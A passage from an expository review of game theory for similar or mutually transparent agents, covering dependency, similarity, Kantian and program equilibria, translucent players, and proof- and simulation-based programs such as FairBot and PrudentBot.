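This fits the criminals better than it fits two copies of a program. The original program causes both copies' decisions, but once they run on separate machines, neither decision influences the other. Spohn recommends taking both boxes in problems with this structure, so his theory seems to recommend defection between such copies, unless they regard the decision as made before the copying. He accepts that if one deletes the arrows between the decisions, "joint defection would ensue as the only rational solution." He also insists that players should see themselves as entangled even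 without communicating, but he describes no mechanism for this. Where the mechanism is clear, it is ordinary causal influence before the choice, and a causal decision theorist can already approve of cooperation arranged in advance.

The theory also has trouble with players who reconsider. Spohn includes a dialogue in which a sceptic points out that a player can break the entanglement and would gain by doing so. The character who speaks for Spohn calls this "the hardest question of all." Someone who plans to reconsider drinking the toxin never gets the money, whereas a prisoner who breaks a joint commitment appears to harm only the partner. Spohn's character suggests that breaking such a commitment might be irrational in itself, then retreats to the claim that players may see their decisions as linked.

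The sceptic also doubts that dependency equilibria are really equilibria, since an equilibrium should stabilise itself. The spokesman answers that a deviation has to stay within the link. Mutual cooperation is then stable, because a player who defects while the link holds expects at most 2, but it is unstable if a player can get 3 by defecting while the partner still cooperates. The definition of a dependency equilibrium assumes that deviations preserve the link, and it can't show that players have no other way to deviate.

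### Too many equilibria

Every finite game has at least one dependency equilibrium, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues also show that no player in a dependency equilibrium can expect less than its security level, the most it can guarantee itself with a single action whatever the others do. The security level in the running example is 1, so the outcome where only one player cooperates and gets 0 is never an equilibrium. The same researchers show that any single combination of actions that is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation qualifies because it is better for both players than mutual defection.

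Many outcomes fall within these bounds. Suppose two players with identical interests get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. If each believes that the other will do the opposite of whatever it does, both actions have an expected payoff of 0, so always failing to coordinate is a dependency equilibrium. It is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. Spohn and colleagues welcome the fact that a fair split is among the equilibria, since people in experiments often propose one. But they acknowledge that when many splits are possible, every one of them is an equilibrium.

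Mathematicians have measured how large these sets tend to be. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game are linear, but those for a dependency equilibrium multiply probabilities together. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, studied the surface or curve on which all of a player's actions have equal conditional payoffs, and named it the Spohn variety. For a typical game in which player i has dᵢ actions, its dimension is:

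d₁d₂…dₙ − 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ − n)

For two players with two actions each, the dimension is 1, so the solutions form a curve. With three actions each the dimension is 4, and with ten it is 81. By contrast, a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025), which describes software for computing these varieties, notes that the curve for a typical two-by-two game is an elliptic curve. In the prisoner's dilemma, a special case, the curve splits into two simpler curves, each of degree 2. In the running example, one contains the symmetric equilibria and the other contains the lopsided ones, and they cross at the distribution with 3/8 and 1/8.

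These dimensions describe all solutions of the equations, many of which aren't probabilities. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, give a two-by-two game whose curves touch the set of probability distributions only at its four corners, where each player is certain to take one action. They also use a wider definition than Spohn's, under which the approximating sequence may contain negative or even complex numbers. By that definition, a lone defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium. In the running example, the cooperator's payoff of 0 would have to equal the value of defecting, 2b + 1, so b would be −1/2. No agent could hold such a belief, so some equilibria in the mathematical literature are not equilibria in Spohn's sense.

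Even on Spohn's stricter definition, the concept predicts little. Any rate of cooperation from 0 to 1 belongs to some equilibrium of the running example, so an observer could not refute the theory by counting how often agents cooperate, and would need to measure how their choices are correlated. For rates strictly between 0 and 1, the theory predicts a conditional difference of exactly 1/2, but it doesn't explain why real agents should be linked to that degree. It treats the difference as part of the equilibrium rather than as an input describing the agents. If the agents' shared code fixed the difference at 0.8, both would strictly prefer to cooperate, and most of the equilibria would disappear.

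Spohn and colleagues point out that a further rule would settle the prisoner's dilemma. If rational players must choose an equilibrium that no other improves on for one player without hurting another, they must cooperate. This rule has to come from outside the theory, however, and it can't choose among the ways of splitting a sum of money. They also prove that players will be in a dependency equilibrium if they know that they all maximize conditional expected payoff and that they all hold the same joint distribution. This takes for granted the agreement in beliefs that one would like to explain. (They also study gradual belief revision that leads to a dependency equilibrium whenever it settles down, and embedded equilibrium later extended linked beliefs to agents that predict their own behaviour.)

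### Two related concepts

The economists Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami proposed a very similar concept, evidential equilibrium, in 2015. As Spohn and colleagues describe it, each player has a "social projection function", which gives the probabilities of the others' actions for each strategy the player could choose. The players are in a consistent evidential equilibrium if each chooses the best strategy according to its own function and correctly predicts the others' actions. The function only has to be correct for the strategy the player chooses, so when both players cooperate, their beliefs about defection again go untested.

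Spohn and colleagues find that the two concepts agree in two-player games, apart from a technicality about mixed strategies. They differ in games with three or more players, because a projection function treats the other players' choices as independent of one another. Ann can believe that her choice is linked to Bob's and to Carol's, but not that Bob's is linked to Carol's, so the three players can't all hold the same beliefs about which choices are linked. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami also see this reasoning as a mental shortcut, while Spohn sees it as fully rational.

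Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist who builds on work by the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, makes a much stronger assumption and gets a much more definite answer. In his non-Nashian equilibria, players predict each other perfectly, and would have done so even if they had chosen differently. For games without ties in the payoffs, one repeatedly deletes every outcome that gives some player less than it could guarantee itself among the outcomes that remain. In the running example, each player can guarantee itself 1, which eliminates both outcomes where only one player cooperates. Among the two outcomes left, cooperating guarantees 2, which eliminates mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation. The procedure never leaves more than one outcome, so the players never have to choose among equilibria, but in some games it leaves none.

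## Equilibria for agents with a known degree of similarity

Dependency equilibria leave the strength of the link between players open, so almost any rate of cooperation fits the theory. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, treat the link as a known fact about the players. They describe it by a similarity b between 0 and 1. (This b is not the earlier probability that the other cooperates if the player defects.)

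Their concept applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and payoffs don't depend on who is who. Suppose everyone plays strategy s. A player who considers switching to s′ expects each other player to make the same switch with probability b, and otherwise to stay with s. Everyone playing s is a similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain from such a switch. For two players, the condition is:

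u(s, s) ≥ (1 − b) × u(s′, s) + b × u(s′, s′)

Here u(s′, s) is the payoff from playing s′ against s.

In the running example, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection gets 1 if the other player also switches and 3 if it doesn't. The expected payoff is 3 − 2b, which is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation when b is at least 1/2. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation gets 2 if the other also switches and 0 if it doesn't. The expected payoff is 2b, which is no better than the 1 from mutual defection when b is at most 1/2. In equilibrium, both players therefore cooperate if b is above 1/2 and defect if it is below. At exactly 1/2, any probability of cooperating is an equilibrium if both players use it.

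The threshold is the same as before because b is the conditional difference. At mutual cooperation, for example, the other player is certain to cooperate if the first does, and cooperates with probability 1 − b if the first defects. The similarity also supplies the off-path belief that Spohn's definition left open, since even a player who is certain to cooperate knows what to expect if it defects. But this belief is assumed, and the concept doesn't explain why the other player would defect too.

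The threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and a lone defector gets 6, the threshold drops to 1/5. With Hofstadter's payoffs, both players defect when b ≤ 1/4 and cooperate when b ≥ 2/3. Between those values, each cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b).

Similarity can also remove a bad equilibrium from a game that already has a good one. In Kundu and colleagues' version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and a hunter who hunts hare always gets 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. But if both plan to hunt hare, switching to stag is worth 5b, so both hunting hare is not a similarity equilibrium when b exceeds 3/5.

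Kundu and colleagues intend the concept to describe how language models reason about similarity scores, not to set a standard of rationality. They accept that a causal decision theorist who sees the similarity as mere correlation will defect at every value of b.

### Kantian equilibrium

When b is 0, nobody joins a deviation, and a similarity equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. When b is 1, everyone joins, so a player compares only outcomes in which all play the same strategy, and the equilibrium is the best of these. Hofstadter's superrational players make the same comparison.

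*How we cooperate … perhaps*, by the economist John Roemer (2015), describes a simple Kantian equilibrium, in which each player asks which action it would most like everyone to take. The name refers to Kant's rule that one should act as one would want all others to act. Roemer distinguishes this from altruism. Two people may build a house together because each wants somewhere to live, without caring whether the other has a home. Roemer's players have ordinary self-interested preferences and differ from Nash players only in how they compare their options.

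Players in a symmetric game agree on which common action is best, but players whose situations differ usually don't. For games with such differences, Roemer (2018) uses a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, in which no player would like everyone to scale their effort up or down by the same factor. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) points out that the result then depends on what each player was doing to begin with.

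Even in a symmetric game, the best common action can give a poor result. Suppose two players get 2 each if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. If each tosses a coin to decide, they get 1 each on average, which is still less than the 2 they would get if they always chose different actions. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) argues that symmetric play seems irrational in such cases, and proposes that Kantian players choose a shared protocol that can assign them different actions.

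Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, built the Kantian comparison into a learning algorithm. Its agents start without knowing the game. Each agent observes the current state, its own reward and whether all agents chose the same action. It updates its estimates only when they did, so it never learns what a lone defector earns. The agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and to sustain a simulated fishery, in groups of up to 200. But the algorithm in effect sets b to 1 without checking who the other agents are, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that defectors can exploit it.

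An older model covers the range between these two extremes. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences would survive evolution if individuals couldn't see each other's preferences. They found that individuals with the surviving preferences give some weight to their own payoff and the rest, the moral weight, to the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. For two players, this is the same weighted sum as in the similarity condition, with b as the moral weight. How strongly individuals tend to meet others with the same preferences determines which moral weight is stable. As with Schwarz's caring agents, a moral weight above 1/2 makes even a causal decision theorist cooperate in the running example.

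### What "70% similar" could mean

A report that two agents are 70% similar doesn't settle whether they should cooperate. If it means that b is 0.7, cooperation has the higher expected payoff in the running example. If it means that their actions will match with probability 0.7, defection does:

| What happens with probability 0.7 | Chance that other cooperates if player cooperates | Chance that other cooperates if player defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
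|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other joins a deviation from mutual cooperation | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Other joins a deviation from mutual defection | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Other makes the same choice as the player | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The two interpretations of a 70% similarity score differ in the remaining 30% of cases. In a similarity equilibrium, the other player does what it was going to do anyway in those cases, so the conditional difference is 0.7. If 70% is instead the chance that the two players' choices match, the other player does the opposite of what the first player does in those cases, which reduces the conditional difference to 0.4. For any score between 50% and 75%, cooperation is the better choice under the first interpretation and defection is better under the second.

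A score might also be the share of test questions on which the agents gave the same answer, but that share provides little information about the conditional difference. In their first prompt, Kundu and colleagues told language models only that they were some percentage similar to their opponent, and the models interpreted this differently. Some took it as a general resemblance, perhaps in style or values, while others took it as a correlation between answers or as the chance that both players were drawing from the same distribution. The researchers then changed the prompt to specify how similarly the agents reason and reach conclusions, but this still doesn't give a conditional probability.

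### Translucent players

A player may also expect the other to respond to a defection because plans can leak. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms that can each cooperate or sue. Suing earns a firm a small reward r and imposes a penalty p on the other. Each firm believes that if it decides to sue, there is a probability ε that the decision will leak and the other firm will sue too. Both firms cooperate if pε is greater than r. With r = 1 and p = 2, the game is the running example with 2 subtracted from every payoff, and the chance of a leak must exceed 1/2 for this condition to hold.

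So ε has the same role as b at mutual cooperation, but not at mutual defection. A firm that learns its rival has decided not to sue still gains by suing, so mutual defection remains stable however likely leaks are. But if an agent switches from defection to cooperation, a similar agent would switch too, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium when b is above 1/2. A leak is also an ordinary causal channel, so a causal decision theorist can cooperate for fear of one.

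Halpern and Pass's formal theory is broader than this example. It gives each player a belief about what the others would do if it switched strategies, whatever the reason. They consider Spohn's work perhaps the closest to theirs. If these beliefs can take any form, common belief in rationality excludes very little. It excludes a strategy only if its highest possible payoff is lower than the lowest possible payoff of some other strategy. The players then repeat this test on the remaining strategies. In the running example, cooperating can yield as much as 2 and defecting as little as 1, so neither is excluded.

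Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, applied the idea to human behaviour. Their player intends to cooperate and expects the other to cooperate with probability β. It also thinks that if it switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability α and defect too. In the running example, cooperating is worth 2β and defecting is worth 2β(1 − α) + 1, so cooperating is better only if αβ exceeds 1/2. If β is 80%, for example, α must exceed 62.5%.

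Nobody can detect a change of plan in an anonymous laboratory game, but Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from face-to-face life into it. They cite an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, and 63% when they didn't. This fits the model, because a player whose choice has already been revealed can't respond to a leak. The result would also fit people who feel that their own reasoning somehow influences the other player's, and Capraro and Halpern say their model can describe such people too. They left the measurement of α to later experiments.

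### Larger groups

In a group of n players with equal similarity b, all the others join a deviation with probability b^(n−1), which shrinks quickly as the group grows. Kundu and colleagues use this to limit how bad a similarity equilibrium can be. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs that a player can get in the game. A player who considers switching to the best common strategy expects the best common payoff if everyone joins, and at most R less than that if anyone doesn't. In equilibrium this switch can't be an improvement, so:

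equilibrium payoff ≥ best common payoff − R × (1 − b^(n−1))

At a similarity of b = 0.9, each player loses at most 10% of the payoff range in a group of two, but may lose up to 61% in a group of ten. Ten players would need a similarity of about 0.988 to limit each player's loss to 10%.

The bound describes a worst case. In the running example, it allows a loss of 0.3 at b = 0.9, while the actual loss is zero. But the loss in the button game that Hofstadter credited to Bob Wolf comes close to the bound. If all twenty players push and get $100 each, a player who considers not pushing will get $1,000 only if the other nineteen also don't push. Pushing therefore remains an equilibrium until b reaches about 0.886. At b = 0.88, each player can be stuck $900 below the best outcome, and the bound allows a loss of $912.

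These figures assume that each player decides independently whether to join. If the other players all run the same program, they might all join or all stay put. The probability that they all join is then b, and the limit at b = 0.9 is 10% for a group of any size. In Wolf's game, pushing would stop being an equilibrium once b exceeded 0.1. Similarity scores for each pair of agents aren't enough to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

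Larger groups can also make cooperation easier, provided that each member's return from a contributed unit doesn't shrink as the group grows. In a public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which grows by some factor before the players share it equally. If the factor is 1.5, Kundu and colleagues' formula makes contributing the only equilibrium above b = 1/3 for two players, 1/2 for three and 0.63 for ten. The threshold rises because each player gets back a smaller share of its own contribution. If every contributed unit instead returns 0.5 to each member, whatever the group's size, the threshold falls from 1/2 for three players to 1/9 for ten, because more players might join in. Capraro and Halpern derive the same condition for translucent players, with αβ in place of b. This condition agrees with experiments in which people contribute more in larger groups.

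They find the opposite for price competition, where the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market and firms that tie for the lowest price share it. A single firm that undercuts the high price leaves the firms that charge it with no sales. If a firm thinks each rival will charge the high price with probability 0.9, and the lowest allowed price is half the highest, charging the high price is irrational once there are eight or more firms.

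### Games without an equilibrium

Every finite symmetric game has a similarity equilibrium at b = 0 and at b = 1, but it may have none in between. Kundu and colleagues prove the second point with a game like rock, paper, scissors in which a player gets 2 for a win, −2 for a loss and 1 for a tie. If both play rock, each gets 1. A player who switches to paper gets 2 if the other stays with rock and 1 if the other also switches, for an average of 2 − b, which exceeds 1 whenever b is below 1. The same argument applies if both play paper or both play scissors.

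Randomising doesn't help. If both players choose evenly among the three actions, each gets 1/3 on average. A player who switches to rock still averages 1/3 if the other keeps randomising, but gets 1 if the other also switches, so switching raises its expected payoff whenever b is above 0. Uneven mixtures fail as well. Unless the players are exact copies, at least one will want to move away from any common strategy, however similar they are.

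A game that resembles the prisoner's dilemma can also have a range of b with no equilibrium. In one version of the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. The outcome where both name 2 is stable only up to b = 2/5, because above that a seller expects to gain by raising its price to 5. The outcome where both name 5 is stable only from b = 1/2, because below that a seller expects to gain by undercutting to 4. There is no equilibrium between 2/5 and 1/2.

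The running example has no such gap, because two-player symmetric games with two actions always have a similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues also show that the best common strategy is the only equilibrium for b close enough to 1 if it is strictly better than every other common strategy and even a small joint move away from it lowers the payoff in proportion to the size of the move. The game with ties does not meet the first condition, because rock, paper and scissors are equally good common strategies.

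### Policies that respond to a measured difference

In a similarity equilibrium, the degree of similarity b is fixed before anyone chooses. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues, 2023), two principals each submit a policy to play on their behalf, so similarity depends on how they design those policies. Before acting, each policy receives a single number, usually a noisy measure of how different the two policies are.

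The simplest policies cooperate if this number is at or below some threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each policy. Suppose the noise is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and both thresholds are 1, so both policies always cooperate. If one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9, its policy will cooperate 80% of the time and the other policy 90%. In the running example, that principal's expected payoff is 2 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2, the same as before. Its own policy cooperates less because its threshold is lower and the measured difference is larger, but only the larger difference affects the other policy. The other policy's cooperation therefore falls half as much, which is again the borderline ratio of 1/2. If cooperation were worth any more to the other player, lowering the threshold would reduce that principal's payoff.

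This reasoning is purely causal. A principal that lowers its threshold changes the number that the other policy receives, which causes that policy to defect more often. Cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium between the principals, which a causal decision theorist can accept, and an evidential decision theorist will agree if the principals choose independently. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute between CDT and EDT by judging the principal's choice of policy instead of the agent's choice of action. The dispute returns, as it did for the copied programs, if the policy is an agent that can reconsider after receiving its number. The equilibrium therefore needs policies that do what their principals chose. It also needs a measure of similarity that the principals can't fake.

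When the noise in the running example is spread evenly, the policies in an equilibrium either both always defect or both have the same threshold, which is above 0 and no higher than the maximum noise. When the noise has a single peak and no limits, as in a normal distribution, the thresholds must again be equal and can't exceed the most likely value of the noise. With normal noise, each policy therefore cooperates at most half the time, for an expected payoff of at most 1.5. The shape of the noise matters, but the amount doesn't, because the principals can scale their thresholds to match it. If the noise has no upper limit, no equilibrium has full cooperation.

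Other measures of difference allow many more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to hold its payoff down, some measure can support it. The measure needs only two values, "same" for the intended pair of policies and "different" if either principal submits anything else, and the policies punish when the value is "different". In the running example, one player could always cooperate while the other does so two-thirds of the time, with payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively. But to support this outcome, the measure must assign "same" to two unlike policies and "different" to one of them paired with its own copy.

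More natural measures rule out such lopsided results. Suppose that the measure treats both players alike, tends to be lowest for copies and reveals little when it is high. Then, in games like the running example, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. If one principal were getting less, it could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the principals could end up there.

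To test whether learning would find the cooperative equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complex prisoner's dilemma. Each action is a mathematical function, and it is more cooperative the closer it is to a fixed cooperative function. Mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −5. The policies were neural networks, and the measure of their similarity was the average distance between their outputs, plus noise. The two networks took turns training, each to improve its own payoff against the other's current policy.

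In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up at mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated policies. In 26 of these runs, the pair then settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs typically differed by about 0.04.

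Without the first stage, both networks would have to learn by chance to cooperate with similar policies, because defecting is the best response to any policy that doesn't reward similarity. The first stage trained them to do this, and by the end of it they cooperated almost fully. They quickly unlearned some of this cooperation once each began training against the other for its own payoff.

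## Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the full text of the other players' programs as input, whereas the policies in a similarity-based equilibrium receive only a single number about each other. The program's output is the player's action in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

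Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) studied games in which programs read each other's code. Tennenholtz (2004) named and formally defined the concept in *Program Equilibrium*. He built it on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His programming language had no loops, which guarantees that every program returns an answer. The setting fits software that makes decisions for its owners. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also applies it to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

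### Cooperating only with exact copies

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz describe essentially the same program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the running example, two players who submit it get 2 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the deviator gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and nobody enforces cooperation.

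The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. An extra space in one of them makes both programs defect. So does a harmless rewording, such as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Two programmers who have the same idea but don't agree on the wording beforehand will get 1 each. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that someone then has to decide in advance which texts belong on the list.

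Looser tests of the text have the opposite problem, because they can accept programs that defect. In an interview with Filan (2026) for *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's text for particular words. He thought the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

### Which outcomes can be equilibria

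Tennenholtz extended the copy-only program to any finite game. All players submit the same program, which lists each player's part and a punishment for each possible deviator. If the programs all match, everyone plays their part. If one player's program differs, the others play whatever holds that player's payoff down the most. This yields a folk theorem, named after similar results for repeated games. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can reach it by choosing their actions independently and it gives each player at least as much as that player could get while the others punish them.

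In the running example, a player can get 1 even if the opponent always defects, so an equilibrium must give each player at least 1. Suppose one player cooperates with probability x and the other with probability y. The first player's payoff is 2y + 1 − x, which is at least 1 when x is no more than 2y. Likewise, the second player's payoff is at least 1 when y is no more than 2x. A pair of cooperation rates can therefore be an equilibrium whenever neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, for payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem rules out little more than severe exploitation, such as one player always cooperating while the other always defects.

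The theorem therefore doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach, or explain how they would come to submit the same text. If one player wants an even split and the other wants the 60% arrangement, they will write different programs, and each program will punish the other. Fortnow notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that Kalai and colleagues proved a more general folk theorem that covers correlated play. That extension adds nothing in the running example, because payoffs there depend only on how often each player cooperates.

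### Cooperating after finding a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the other program with one's own code as input and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each run starts another run, and neither program ever returns an answer.

Barasz and colleagues design programs that prove things about each other's code instead of running it. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with it, then cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs because any text can be encoded as a number. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

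It is less obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot. Both could cooperate, or both could defect because neither found a proof, and either outcome seems consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles which one happens. Suppose that a system such as Peano Arithmetic can prove the sentence "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P. By the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. Surprisingly, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that sentence for every P, because it can't prove that its own proofs are always reliable.

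Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev found, then runs as follows:

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true. Peano Arithmetic can establish both facts from the programs' code.
2. A proof of "A and B" would also supply a proof of A and a proof of B.
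3. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the apparent regress in which each program needs the other to go first. It uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose S has a proof. The programs can check that proof, derive that they will both cooperate, and so cooperate. This shows that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That statement is S, so S has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

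Since the argument concerns only what the programs do, two FairBots cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages or, within limits, different axioms. As described, FairBot isn't quite a program, because no algorithm can always tell whether a proof exists. (A resource-bounded version of Löb's theorem gives the same result for FairBots that search only up to a sufficiently long length.)

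### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever it reads. In the running example this earns FairBot 2, when defecting would have earned it 3. FairBot checks only that the other program cooperates. It doesn't check whether that program would still have cooperated if FairBot had defected, which the conditional difference also depends on. Against CooperateBot the difference is zero, so under the 1/2 rule FairBot should defect.

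Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a test of this kind. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and that the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. DefectBot stands in for a PrudentBot that defects. CooperateBot fails the test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

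The additional test needs stronger axioms. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with its own copies.

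Barasz and colleagues regard defecting against CooperateBot as obviously correct. Oesterheld was less sure when Filan raised the question. He said that a rock with "cooperate" written on it isn't worth cooperating with, but a CooperateBot that a strategic opponent submitted might be. The opponent could have chosen at random from a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot, followed by a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, and continues in the same way. A player that exploits CooperateBot would lose the cooperation of the next program in the series.

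### Cooperating after a simulation

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the other program and stopped the endless loop by having his program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own code as input and copies the result.

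When two such programs meet, each simulation usually starts another, but at every level there is a chance ε that the program cooperates outright, which ends the chain. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, and each program above copies that cooperation. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The outright cooperation corresponds to tit for tat's first move.

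To see when this is stable in the running example, suppose that one player submits Oesterheld's program and the other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability x. The simulation gives the second program the same input as the actual game does, so it can't cooperate only when the first program is simulating it. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the other player expects:

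2(ε + (1 − ε)x) + (1 − x) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x

The payoff increases with x when ε is below 1/2, so full cooperation is the best reply. At exactly 1/2, every x gives 2. The 1/2 rule gives the same limit, because Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 1 if the other program does and with probability ε if it doesn't, a conditional difference of 1 − ε. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 to a lone defector, 1 for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator, and in that game ε can be as high as 2/3.

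Lowering ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. The average number of simulations in a chain is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. Against DefectBot, the program's expected payoff is 1 − ε, instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. Like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

### Three or more players

With three players, a program that simulates both others with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) further simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, this number exceeds 1, and the simulations may multiply forever. A program could instead pick one player at random to simulate, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game in which this fails.

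In their game, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 units each, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 units between players 2 and 3 in either direction. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11. Even if player 1 then takes 3 away, player 2 still has 8, more than it gets from cooperating, so player 3 must also defect to bring player 2 down to 5. The punishment works only if player 1 takes from the player who defected first. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation.

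Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs access to one shared sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how deep the simulations go, so a program can simulate all the others at once, at every earlier step, and detect which one defected first. This lets simulation-based programs sustain almost everything that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows, namely any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than it would get under punishment. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation-based programs can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared random numbers. They can still reach full cooperation in the three-player example, because each player's action there adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff regardless of what the others do. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) also adapts Oesterheld's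 program to more than two players, in games where players have private information.

### Whether different cooperative programs work together

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that programs designed by different research groups can cooperate with each other. It covers FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulation program and CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. Any two of them cooperate, and each pair is an equilibrium. They therefore avoid the failure of the copy-only program, which cooperates with none of them.

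When FairBot meets the simulation program, the simulation program cooperates if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulation program does. So if there is a proof that the simulation program cooperates, it cooperates. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

The simulation program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot can't prove that the program always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore adjusts PrudentBot to require only that the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the simulation program cooperates only with probability ε.

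| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an extra space | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| CIMCIC | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulation program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |

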